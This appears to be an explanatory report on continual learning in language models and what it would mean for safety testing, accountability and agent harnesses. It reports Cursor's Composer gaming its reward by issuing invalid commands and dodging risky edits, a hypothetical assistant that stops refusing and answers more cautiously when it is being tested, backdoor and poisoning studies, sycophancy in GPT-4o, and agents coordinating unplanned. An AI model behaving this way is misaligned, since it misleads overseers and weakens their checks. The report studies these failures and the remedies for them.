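A standard language model stops learning when its developer finishes training it. Users can point out its mistakes, but this does not change its weights. Developers could keep training the model on what it encounters, but then they face catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns something new loses much of what it knew before. Researchers first saw this in very small networks more than 35 years ago. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 overview in the online AI publication Transformer, reports some evidence that larger language models forget more.

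Forgetting follows from the way training works. The model makes a prediction, and the training program measures the error and shifts each weight slightly to reduce it. Each weight contributes to many answers, so training only on a new subject also shifts weights that older abilities depend on. The program does not correct this damage, because the training data contain no old examples that would reveal it.

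A hypothetical model with only two weights shows the effect. It multiplies each of two input numbers by its own weight and adds the results. After learning that the input (1, 0) should give 1, its weights are 1 and 0. It now has to learn that (1, 1) should give 0, but its output is 1. Because the two inputs are equal, training lowers both weights by the same amount until the error disappears, at 0.5 and −0.5. The new answer is now right, but the answer for (1, 0) has dropped from 1 to 0.5. Training on both examples together would have found weights of 1 and −1, which give the right answer for both.

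Developers can therefore reduce forgetting by mixing old data with the new, but this requires keeping the old data and training on some of it again. They can also freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. The most common method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. Transformer compares adapters to sticky notes in a cookbook, which work for small changes but would not turn the cookbook into a manual on a different subject.

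### A model that writes its own training material

The *Mint* column relies on *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that describes a method called SEAL. A model reads something new and writes a "self-edit", which can be a list of a passage's implications or a choice of training settings. A program then uses the self-edit to fine-tune the model with an adapter. The researchers test the updated model, keep the self-edits that improved its results, and train the model to write more self-edits like those.

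"Self-Adapting Language Models" tested SEAL on puzzles from ARC, which require the solver to infer a rule from a few examples. A Llama model with one billion parameters solved none of the puzzles when it only read the examples. Self-edits, which here are training settings the model writes for itself, worked 20% of the time before the model had practised writing them and 72.5% of the time afterwards. Training settings designed by people worked every time.

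The columnist says the model went from solving no puzzles to solving over 70% of them, which makes the result sound broader than it was. The researchers tested this small model on only eight puzzles, which they had picked from those it could solve with the best settings. The 72.5% is the share of 40 self-edits, five for each puzzle, that led to a correct answer. The researchers also applied each self-edit separately, so the model did not build up skill from one puzzle to the next.

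A second experiment was closer to learning on the job. A Qwen model with seven billion parameters was trained on short passages and then answered questions about them without seeing the text again.

| Training material | Correct answers after one passage | Correct answers after 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the model's notes, before practice | 39.7% | 41.0% |
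| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and the model's notes, after practice | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone barely helped, while the model's own notes helped considerably. This is an advance because the small model learned to write training material at least as useful to it as material written by GPT-4.1.

Zweiger and colleagues then gave the model a series of passages, updated it after each one, and tested it on all the earlier ones. Its accuracy on the earlier passages declined gradually but did not collapse. The researchers had built in nothing to prevent forgetting, so a later version might do better. *STABLE* (2025) describes one attempt, a gate that checks each self-edit for forgetting and rejects or weakens the harmful ones. This protects old knowledge, but the model learns less from the edits that the gate blocks.

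SEAL would also be hard to run as a product. Testing a single self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds, and one round of training on the passages took about six hours on two data-centre processors. The method needs a way to check whether each update helped. In the experiment, every passage came with questions and correct answers, which customer conversations don't have.

### Nested Learning

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues at Google (2025) tried to reduce forgetting by changing the design of the model. *Nested Learning* points out that a standard language model works at two extreme speeds. Its attention mechanism adapts immediately to the text it is reading but keeps nothing afterwards, and its trained weights, which hold what it learned in training, don't change while it is in use.

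Their model, Hope, adds update speeds in between. Some blocks of weights update after every short stretch of text and others only after a long one. The fast blocks pick up and lose new material quickly, while the slow blocks hold more lasting knowledge and can partly restore what the fast ones have lost.

To measure forgetting, the researchers had models learn to translate two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in their input. When the models learned each language separately, Hope did as well as an ordinary model or better. When they learned one after the other, the ordinary model's scores fell dramatically. Hope forgot less with each added level of memory, and with three levels it nearly matched the ordinary model's scores from learning each language separately. This is good evidence that updating memory at several speeds reduces forgetting over two tasks, but a model in everyday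 use would have to learn thousands.

The researchers also trained versions of Hope from scratch, the largest with 1.3 billion parameters. This largest version averaged 58.0% on language and common-sense tests, compared with 53.4% for a standard model of the same size. It was much worse at finding one of several similar items in a text of 16,000 tokens (words or word fragments), scoring 14.8% compared with the standard model's 61.4%. A hybrid that kept standard attention scored 60.8%, so a practical system would probably combine the two designs.

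Google's announcement was more optimistic than the paper. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) states the aim as to "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting. The paper concludes that forgetting is not "solved" in general, because a network with limited capacity has to lose something to make room for new information. The two-weight model could fit two examples, but it usually could not have fit a third, unrelated one as well.

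Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning was not a breakthrough and probably just made the model "forget a little bit less". The roboticist Chris Paxton thought Hope was still far from use beyond toy tasks. When an investor asked Behrouz how close the work came to full continual learning, he said that it might be enough but that he doubted it.

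### Results from 2026

The chipmaker Nvidia published a method called end-to-end test-time training, which S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026) identified as a possible route to continual learning. While the model reads a long text, it predicts each next token and adjusts its weights when the prediction is wrong. Because the text contains the right answers, the method does not need the prepared questions that SEAL depends on. But learning to predict a document does not teach the model which parts are true or worth remembering, so a model that learned this way from its users could also learn their mistakes.

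Continual learning already works well in some narrow industrial systems. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested it on five years of maintenance data from the engineering company Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. The prediction model had to learn each new configuration without getting worse on the older ones, and the machines produced too much data for Bosch to store everything and retrain repeatedly. Continual learning reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives, including ordinary fine-tuning and separate models for each configuration.

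The Bosch system is not a language model, and its task is much easier to check than a general assistant's. It makes one kind of prediction, and maintenance records later show whether it was right. A general assistant does thousands of kinds of work, often for people who never report whether the answer was good.

### What is already on sale

Several products give users some of the benefits of continual learning, although S&P Global notes that most generative AI systems do not update their weights during use.

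| Product | What changes | How it differs from a general model that changes its own weights |
|---|---|---|
| Memory feature in a chatbot | Notes that the model reads again later | The weights stay fixed |
| Summaries a model writes for itself during long tasks | The text the model has in front of it | The weights stay fixed, and the model loses whatever the summary omits |
| Adapters for Google's Gemini models | A small set of additional weights | The customer chooses the data and starts the training, and the main model stays fixed |
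| Datawizz's Continuous Learning | The weights of a specialised model | The customer's team tests each update before release |
| Cursor Tab | The weights of one model that all users share | Cursor runs the training, and the model only suggests code edits |
| Cursor Composer | The weights of one shared programming model | Cursor runs the training and tests each version before release |

Datawizz (2026), a start-up that sells tools for specialised language models, describes its product as configurable and "not always-on". The product turns events such as a customer reopening a support ticket into training data.

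Cursor's products come closest to continual learning. One of them, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it for the programmer to accept or ignore. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jain (2025) explains how the company trains the model on those choices through reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they earn a reward.

In Jain's simplified example, the model gets a reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for making no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

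This training works properly only on data from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version before it can collect data for the next. In September 2025 one cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. Jain contrasts this with most other providers, which release a new model every few months.

By March 2026 Cursor was applying the same approach to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company could release an improved version every five hours. In a comparison on real users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The gains are modest, but a company that updates several times a day can accumulate many of them.

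Composer also learned to exploit its reward. Cursor discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to avoid penalties by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it avoided risky edits by asking the user questions instead, because it received no penalty for code it did not write. The engineers noticed both habits and changed the reward, but a model that updated itself without human oversight could have kept them.

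Cursor already sells continual learning under a broad definition, because use of its models leads to lasting changes in their weights. But the models have no control over what they learn, and anything lasting they learn about one customer carries over to all the others. Jackson and colleagues write that the training signal is noisy and that they need large batches of data to see progress. Each Composer cycle uses billions of tokens, and Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. A private model for one person would have only a tiny fraction of that data to learn from.

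### An illustration of the serving cost

A model that learns separately for each user also costs more to run. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, each taking up one byte. One copy takes up a terabyte, so private copies for a million users take up a million terabytes. If each user instead has an adapter 0.1% of the model's size, the adapters take up a gigabyte each, or a thousand terabytes in total.

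Private copies also prevent users from sharing the same computation. To produce a token, a processor has to read the model's weights from memory, and this often takes longer than the arithmetic. Providers therefore handle many users' requests in a batch, so that the processor reads each weight once for all of them. If every user has different weights, the processor has to read a separate model for each user.

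| Arrangement | Storage for a million users | Data read to produce one token for each of 100 users |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 1 terabyte | 1 terabyte |
| A shared model with private adapters | About 1 petabyte | 1.1 terabytes |
| Private copies | 1 exabyte | 100 terabytes |

The figures in the last column are for a model that uses all its weights for every token. Many large models use only some of them, which lowers the figures and narrows the gap, but private copies remain far more expensive. The provider also has to keep each copy in fast memory while its owner is away, or make the owner wait while it loads.

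These costs make a private copy of a very large model unrealistic for an ordinary subscriber. They matter less to a company with thousands of employees, who could share one copy and send enough requests to fill its batches. Adapters are cheap enough for individuals but store less new information. Cursor avoids the cost of private copies by giving all its users the same weights. Cost therefore explains why nobody sells a personal frontier model that updates its own weights, but not why nobody sells a shared or company-wide one.

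### The commercial pull

Companies have strong reasons to want continual learning. The *Mint* columnist describes a law firm whose model keeps learning from the firm's legal opinions, its deals and partners' edits to junior lawyers' drafts. Over time, the model would absorb the judgement of the firm's best lawyers. Cursor is already exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations.

Customers would also see fewer repeated mistakes. Microsoft notes that today's agents often treat each interaction as if it were the first, and its researchers have proposed a training method in which an agent reflects on what went wrong and retains the lesson. S&P Global adds that models able to adapt would stay useful longer and handle new situations better. Developers would save money if they could add new knowledge without a large training run.

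Learning in the weights could also benefit a developer by making it harder for customers to leave. A law firm can copy its notes and documents to a competitor's chatbot, but it cannot move what a model has learned in its weights, because those weights only work in that model. If the developer also keeps the weights on its own servers, a firm that leaves loses years of training. Customers can have the same problem when they switch to a new model from the same developer, since an adapter for the old model will not normally work with the new one. They may therefore prefer written memory even when learning in the weights works better.

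With this much money at stake, withholding a reliable system would be costly for a developer, and a competitor might launch first.

### When might it arrive?

Some people at the leading laboratories expect continual learning soon. In August 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had "some evidence" that the problem was not as difficult as it seems. Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. In October 2026 the *Mint* columnist still described released models as having frozen weights, so there was little public sign that the prediction had come true. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told people to expect a major change in the algorithms and estimated that the solution was three to five big papers away, which is hard to convert into a date.

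Others think continual learning may not need a separate solution. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argues that developers can get something indistinguishable from human learning just by continuing to scale up their systems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz believes language models would transform the world even if they never learned continually. Several models can already take in one to two million tokens at once and search stored documents for more. A model could also record its experience in notes after each task and pass them on to its successor, while ordinary training improved general ability.

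This approach depends on how much of a job people or models can write down. Notes work well for facts, such as which format a client prefers. They work less well for skills that even experts struggle to put into words, and they take up space. If a model reserved 500,000 tokens for notes and added 5,000 a day, it would fill the space in 100 days unless it condensed the notes or moved some into documents it could look up. Better models should be able to write shorter notes and find the right document more often, so the approach could become much more useful before it reaches its limits.

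A third group expects a long wait. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in June 2025 and did not expect a solution within a few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed that it was a major bottleneck. Liu sets the most demanding standard, which neither SEAL nor Hope fully meets. He says a model would have to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it is trying to solve, and learn from the result without overwriting what it already knows.

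These forecasts differ partly because people mean different things by continual learning. Developers already update shared models frequently, and written memory is improving. A general model that chooses what to learn and retains it for years is much further from anything researchers have demonstrated.

### Could a laboratory be keeping it secret?

Amodei's remark is the closest thing to a hint that a lab has more than it has made public, and according to Transformer, it led some people online to wonder what Anthropic knew. But Amodei did not say that Anthropic was holding anything back, and evidence that a problem is easier than it looks does not mean that a product is nearly finished.

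If safety were the only obstacle, a developer could still offer the system to a few trusted customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. No developer appears to have done this with continual learning. Chinese companies rarely publish safety tests and have much to gain from overtaking their American competitors, but as far as is publicly known, they have not released a general model that learns continually either. An unsolved technical problem would explain the lack of releases better than a shared caution that no developer has announced.

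A company could, however, be using an early version internally. Most of the cost and reliability problems would be smaller, because it would need only one copy for its engineers, who could tolerate faults and reverse a bad update. Outsiders would probably not find out unless the company told them.

The public evidence therefore suggests that a general model that learns during use is not ready, but it cannot rule out a secret one. Safety may still be part of the reason for the delay, because training that overwrites old knowledge can also overwrite a model's refusals. The columnist acknowledges this problem and writes that developers will have to address it before release, which also implies that work remains.

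## What would continual learning do to safety testing and accountability?

Developers currently train a model, fix its weights and then test it. Outside evaluators, including government safety institutes, examine the same fixed model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that the results hold until the developer releases a new version, because people use the same model that evaluators tested. If the weights kept changing in use, the results would describe an earlier version of the model.

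Even now, the system people use can differ from the one that was tested. Developers can update hosted models without saying much about it, and a better harness can improve performance without any change to the weights. But an evaluator who doubts a result can still repeat the test on the same version.

### Six months with a coding assistant

The Oxford article describes a hypothetical coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, evaluators find that it refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default. After release, its weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions.

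Over six months of legitimate work with security researchers, CodeBot gets better at exploiting vulnerabilities. It also refuses fewer requests. Many users who object to a refusal are professionals or annoyed programmers, so training that rewards user satisfaction teaches the model to comply when they object. CodeBot may also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions typical of safety tests and answer them more cautiously than ordinary requests.

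All three changes are hypothetical, but experiments support some more than others. There is good evidence that further training weakens refusals, although the experiments used prepared datasets instead of months of conversation. Models could plausibly gain dangerous knowledge too, since they clearly gain skills from fine-tuning. But when Wallace and colleagues deliberately trained gpt-oss in cybersecurity, it improved little, so casual exposure to security work might add even less.

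The claim that models would learn to behave differently when tested has the weakest support. The Oxford article cites no experiment in which learning from users had this effect, and training would have to reward caution specifically during tests. This could happen if evaluators' conversations entered the training data along with everyone else's. Cursor's Composer did learn to satisfy a measure without doing the work, by issuing invalid commands to avoid penalties.

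### Harmless training can weaken refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 chat model before and after fine-tuning on ordinary collections of instructions and answers. GPT-4 rated the models' answers to 330 harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5. After one pass through Alpaca, a harmless dataset, the share of answers with the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2.

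Some of their other results are worrying for a model like CodeBot. Training in smaller batches generally did more damage, and a model that learns from a single user would have only small batches. Refusals also weakened more in some categories than in others, and malware was among those that consistently weakened most.

The damage to safety training depends heavily on the data used for further training. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama 2 model to refuse harmful requests and then fine-tuned it on a harmless task. Harmful requests then succeeded 66.0% of the time if the task was school mathematics, 46.4% if it was writing Python code, and 6.2% if it was judging whether sentences from film reviews were positive. The mathematics and film-review datasets each had 5,000 examples, so the amount of training is a poor guide to how much safety a model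 has lost.

Both studies looked at a single round of fine-tuning, but a model that learns continually would go through many. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on five subjects in turn, with 5,000 examples for each. Their safety score, out of 100, combines refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and lack of bias.

| Subjects learned so far | Ordinary fine-tuning | With 10% safety examples mixed in | With SafeAnchor |
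|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Medicine | 78.3 | 82.5 | 89.8 |
| Medicine and law | 61.5 | 73.8 | 87.1 |
| The above and programming | 43.6 | 64.8 | 85.2 |
| The above and finance | 32.7 | 57.2 | 83.4 |
| The above and science | 24.9 | 50.9 | 81.6 |

After the first three subjects, the model's score on a general knowledge test had dropped only from 46.1 to 44.8, so an evaluator who checked only its abilities would have seen almost no change.

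SafeAnchor, the researchers' own protection method, estimates which changes to the adapter's weights would most affect safe behaviour and removes most of those changes from each update. After each subject, it tests the model again and retrains it on safety examples if its refusal rate has fallen more than 5% below the original. With three subjects, SafeAnchor lowered performance on those subjects by only 1.3 points.

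Even with this protection, the model lost about two points per subject. At that rate, it would lose half its safety score after about 23 updates. A developer releasing a version every five hours, as Cursor has done with Composer, would make that many updates in about five days. This is only an illustration, because each update in the experiment taught a whole new subject, and nobody knows whether the decline would stay steady. The study is also a preprint that tested old models with seven billion parameters, so its exact figures may not apply to frontier models.

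### Poisoning a model through its users

Some users will try to change a model on purpose. Data poisoning means planting examples in the training data that teach a model unwanted behaviour. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attack needs about the same number of these examples however large the dataset is.

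Researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, 250 planted documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough. The researchers also fine-tuned finished models to give harmful answers when a trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

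Further training on clean data slowly weakened one of the planted behaviours, and the study did not test whether any would survive realistic safety training. A model that kept learning might recover as it received more clean data, but attackers could also keep sending it new examples.

A chatbot user can't plant documents directly, but can write prompts and rate the answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attacker who could do only these two things, mainly on an open model with seven billion parameters. When 200 of 2,000 rated examples were malicious, the model wrote insecure code in 60% of its answers to open programming requests, and its general test performance hardly changed.

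Invented facts were much harder to plant. Even when half of the 10,000 examples were malicious, the model repeated the false claim in only 16% of open answers. It seems easier to make a model prefer something it can already do than to teach it something new. Commercial providers may also filter out suspicious ratings, but the researchers could not test this. Insecure code is still a serious risk for an assistant like CodeBot, because such code looks normal and often works.

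If someone succeeds in poisoning a shared model, every user is affected. Poisoning a private copy affects only its owner, but that owner may be a company whose employees all depend on the copy.

### What happened to GPT-4o

In the closest real case, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

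OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score answers for qualities such as correctness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. A similar process makes CodeBot stop refusing requests, although OpenAI reported flattery and agreement, not a loss of refusals.

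OpenAI tested the update before releasing it, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. The standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the trial users had responded well. The trial was a poor check for sycophancy because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded.

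OpenAI already knew it did not want this behaviour. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's published specification for its models has a whole section against sycophancy. He found it concerning that OpenAI had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

By Sunday 27 April the fault was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to test for sycophancy before release and to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch.

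### Rolling back millions of copies

OpenAI changed GPT-4o through one central update, not through learning from each conversation, so it had one faulty model to diagnose and an earlier version to restore. If every user had a copy that learned separately, the developer would first have trouble noticing a fault. Hundreds of millions of people saw the same change in GPT-4o, and their complaints concerned the same model. With separate copies, each fault might affect only one person, and someone whose copy had learned to flatter them might never complain.

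The developer would then have to decide how far back to go. It could return every copy to the original model, but users would lose everything their copies had learned. If it had saved earlier versions of each copy, it could instead restore the last good one. With a one-gigabyte adapter per user, 30 daily versions for a million users would take 30 petabytes. A large company could store that much, but finding the last good version of each copy would mean testing many versions of many copies.

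Copies on users' own computers would be harder still to repair. Wilf-Townsend (2025) notes in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that learning could happen either on the developer's servers or on infrastructure the user controls. In the second case, as with open weights, the developer might be unable to make anyone install a repaired version.

### Private data in the weights

If the law firm in the Mint column trained its model on all its work, one client's secrets could end up in a model the firm also uses for that client's competitor. The firm could not restrict access to those secrets as it can with a document, because they would be spread across the model's weights.

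Removing a secret from the weights later would also be hard. The firm could give each client a separate adapter and delete it when the work ends, but then the model would not use what it learned from one client in its work for the next, which was the reason for training it on all of them. It would be safer to keep confidential facts in notes and use the weights only for general skills, but the corrections that teach a skill often contain those facts too.

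Monitoring creates another privacy problem because a developer might have to inspect a private copy, and the conversations that shaped it, to check what it has learned. Wilf-Townsend warns that continuously monitoring individual copies could raise real privacy concerns, especially if regulators required it.

### Who is responsible for a changed model?

Wilf-Townsend gives the example of an insurance agent. A developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination in its model. A software company then retrains the model for the insurance industry, and an insurance agent uses the resulting product for some time. The agent unintentionally changes the model until it discriminates illegally against clients.

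The agent's use caused the change, but the agent probably knew much less than the developer about how to detect or prevent it. The software company knew the industry and chose to adapt the model for it. With fixed models, the company that understands the model best often controls its abilities and safeguards. Continual learning would give users more of that control without giving them the same understanding of the model.

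The *Mint* columnist proposes treating developers like electricity companies, whose responsibility ends at the customer's meter. Developers would first have to build safeguards that survive continual learning. After that, the organisations that deploy the models would be strictly liable, so they would pay for any resulting harm however careful they had been. This would make those organisations cautious and protect developers from claims over uses they could not see.

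However, the comparison with electricity is imperfect, because an AI developer designs the process by which the model changes, whereas an electricity company does not design a customer's wiring. A household can also hire an electrician to inspect its wiring, but few insurance agents could find anyone to inspect a model's weights. The results from SafeAnchor suggest that developers cannot yet meet the columnist's first condition, at least over many updates.

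Liability would make more sense if it depended on what each party controlled. A developer would answer for the learning method and its built-in limits, a company that retrained the model for that retraining, and a user for deliberate misuse. Courts would then need to know when the harmful change happened, which is difficult without records of the model at each stage.

### Would the proposed remedies work?

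The Oxford article suggests several remedies but acknowledges that none is fully developed. One is a limit on drift, which would require new tests once a model has changed by a certain amount from the version evaluators examined. It is hard to choose what to measure. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes earlier research on "safety basins", regions of possible weights where a model stays safe until it reaches the edge, where its safety collapses suddenly. A small change near an edge could therefore do more harm than a large one elsewhere.

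Developers would do better to measure behaviour, such as the refusal rate, and always compare it with that of the original tested model. If a rule allowed each update to lose 5% of the previous refusal rate, a model could lose 40% of its original rate over ten updates without breaking the rule. Developers could use drift limits to decide when to test again, but a model within the limits might still have problems that nobody measured.

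Update logs would record what a model learned from and when. They would help a developer choose a version to restore and help a court trace the cause of harm. They would be less useful as a warning. In Alssum and colleagues' experiment, the most damaging data was school mathematics, which nobody reading a log would have found suspicious. Detailed logs would also store private conversations that users might want deleted.

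A developer could also separate the parts of a model that learn from the parts that keep it safe. In ordinary models, the same weights support both abilities and refusals. SafeAnchor separates the two approximately, and a strict version of the separation reduced performance on the new subjects by 4.4 points. A developer that runs the model on its own servers could also put a fixed misuse filter outside the model, where learning cannot change it. This may be the most practical form of separation today, but the filter would have to keep working as the model's abilities grow.

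Repeated testing is the most direct remedy. One concern in the Oxford article is that a model could learn from its tests how to pass them. A developer can largely avoid this by testing a frozen copy and keeping the test conversations out of the training data. Short automated tests might even be practical for every copy. Guo and colleagues' check of 200 harmful prompts took just under five minutes on two data-centre processors. Checking a million copies of such a small model every day would occupy about 6,700 processors around the clock. But no institute could have experts spend days questioning each copy about biological weapons.

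Alssum and colleagues found that repair can work well for a single update. When they mixed a small set of safety examples, with the original model's responses, into the mathematics training, the success rate of harmful requests fell from 66.0% to 0.5%. But in a harder test, where a tenth of the training data was harmful, the repaired model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. Repair may also not hold up over hundreds of updates. When Guo and colleagues mixed safety examples into each round of training, the safety score fell more slowly than with ordinary fine-tuning but still dropped from 91.4 to 50.9 over five updates.

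The last remedy is to check a model's internal mechanisms. The Oxford article compares present evaluations to a driving test for a car that then rebuilds its own engine. If researchers knew which parts of a model produced refusals, they could check those parts after every update and might find damage before the model's behaviour changed. But the tools for this were made for models that don't change, and the mechanisms may move within a model as it learns. When Guo and colleagues did not update SafeAnchor's estimate of which weight changes mattered for safety, the final safety score dropped from 85.2 to 80.1. A check designed for the original model's mechanisms could become outdated in the same way.

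### Frequent central updates

A developer may be able to offer most of the benefits of continual learning without letting the released model change itself. It can collect feedback, train one new version, test it and release it to everyone, as Cursor does several times a day. CodeBot would then learn about new programming libraries within days, and written notes could hold each team's conventions. A large company that wanted its own model could have a separate copy and test each update before using it.

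This approach gives evaluators a fixed model again, but less time to test it. An outside institute can't do weeks of expert testing on a version that lasts five hours. The developer could run automated tests on every version and ask for a full evaluation on a schedule, or whenever those tests showed a change in dangerous abilities or refusals. Small changes could still accumulate unnoticed between full evaluations.

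GPT-4o is evidence both for and against this approach. OpenAI tested a central update and still released it with a serious fault to hundreds of millions of people, but it found the fault and restored the old version within days. Frequent updates can also improve safety, because they let a developer repair a newly discovered weakness sooner than it could with two updates a year.

Supporters of release can also point out that part of the risk already exists. Qi and colleagues weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals through a fine-tuning service that OpenAI was already selling. Continual learning would make such changes automatic and much more common, often without the customer noticing. The case for waiting is therefore strongest for private copies that learn without anybody testing them. Central updates would be the weakest substitute for these copies, but for very large models, the copies would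 also cost developers the most to run.

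## Why are new functions for AI agents released in stages?

Anthropic and OpenAI have expanded what their models can do by adding functions to the harness, the software around the model. They often release these functions to a small group first. A function is easier to withdraw than published weights, because the developer can switch it off in the next update. But by then a model may have used it to do something irreversible, such as deleting a user's emails.

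### How a harness turns text into actions

An agent is a model in a harness that lets it act. Suppose a user asks an agent to find an invoice and forward it. The harness sends the model the request and a list of tools. The model can only write text, so it requests an email search for "invoice" by writing a line in an agreed format. The harness recognises the format, runs the search and adds the results to the text the model reads next. The model then writes another call, and the loop continues until the model reports that it has finished or the harness stops it.

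*MedicalHarness* (2026) defines a harness as three procedures: one selects what the model reads at each step, one carries out the model's output and records the result, and one decides when to stop. The agent is the model together with its harness, so changing any of these procedures creates a different agent even if the weights stay the same.

Browser control lets an agent click and type on websites, so it can use services that have no API. It also means the agent reads text written by strangers while logged in to the user's accounts. An agent that runs unattended for a long time can keep trying after a failure, even when a safeguard blocked it. Wider permissions let the agent act without stopping for approval, which removes chances for a person to object.

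Using several agents at once speeds up large tasks but makes it harder to tell who requested what. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a sub-agent receives another agent's instructions where the user's message would normally be, so every task looks authorised. Agents can also coordinate in ways nobody planned. In a July 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents built their own message board, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

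### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games in which players have to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which selected customers received first, scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another with the same weights.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the two harnesses differed. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next. When the conversation gets too long, it replaces older material with a summary (compaction).

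| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but even at maximum effort the gap is almost 36 points. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and that 7.8%.

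OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining reasoning and turning on compaction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Without those settings, the model lost its private reasoning after every action and had to work out the game again. The harness also discarded the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters.

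The Standard score is better for comparing models, while the Adapter score is closer to the performance a customer can get. Developers should base release decisions on tests of the Adapter kind, because a safety evaluation in a harness that discards the model's reasoning could miss abilities that appear when someone changes two settings.

How much the harness affects performance varies. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a set of software tasks in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. With the newer Claude Opus 5, *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found almost no difference on 45 tasks when Claude Code lacked its file-editing tools, lacked its command line or was replaced with a year-old release. The model presumably worked around each change, so withholding a single tool from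 a strong model may do little to limit what it can do.

Researchers disagree about whether stronger models generally gain less from a better harness. *Beyond the Model* (2026) found that they usually do when fixing software bugs. But *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a comparison on general assistant tasks in which the most capable model gained the most at the harder level. So a developer can't predict how a new function will affect a newer model from its effect on an older one.

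### A browser agent for 1,000 people

Prompt injection means hiding hostile instructions in content that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email. The model receives both the user's request and the attacker's instructions as text, and may follow the attacker's.

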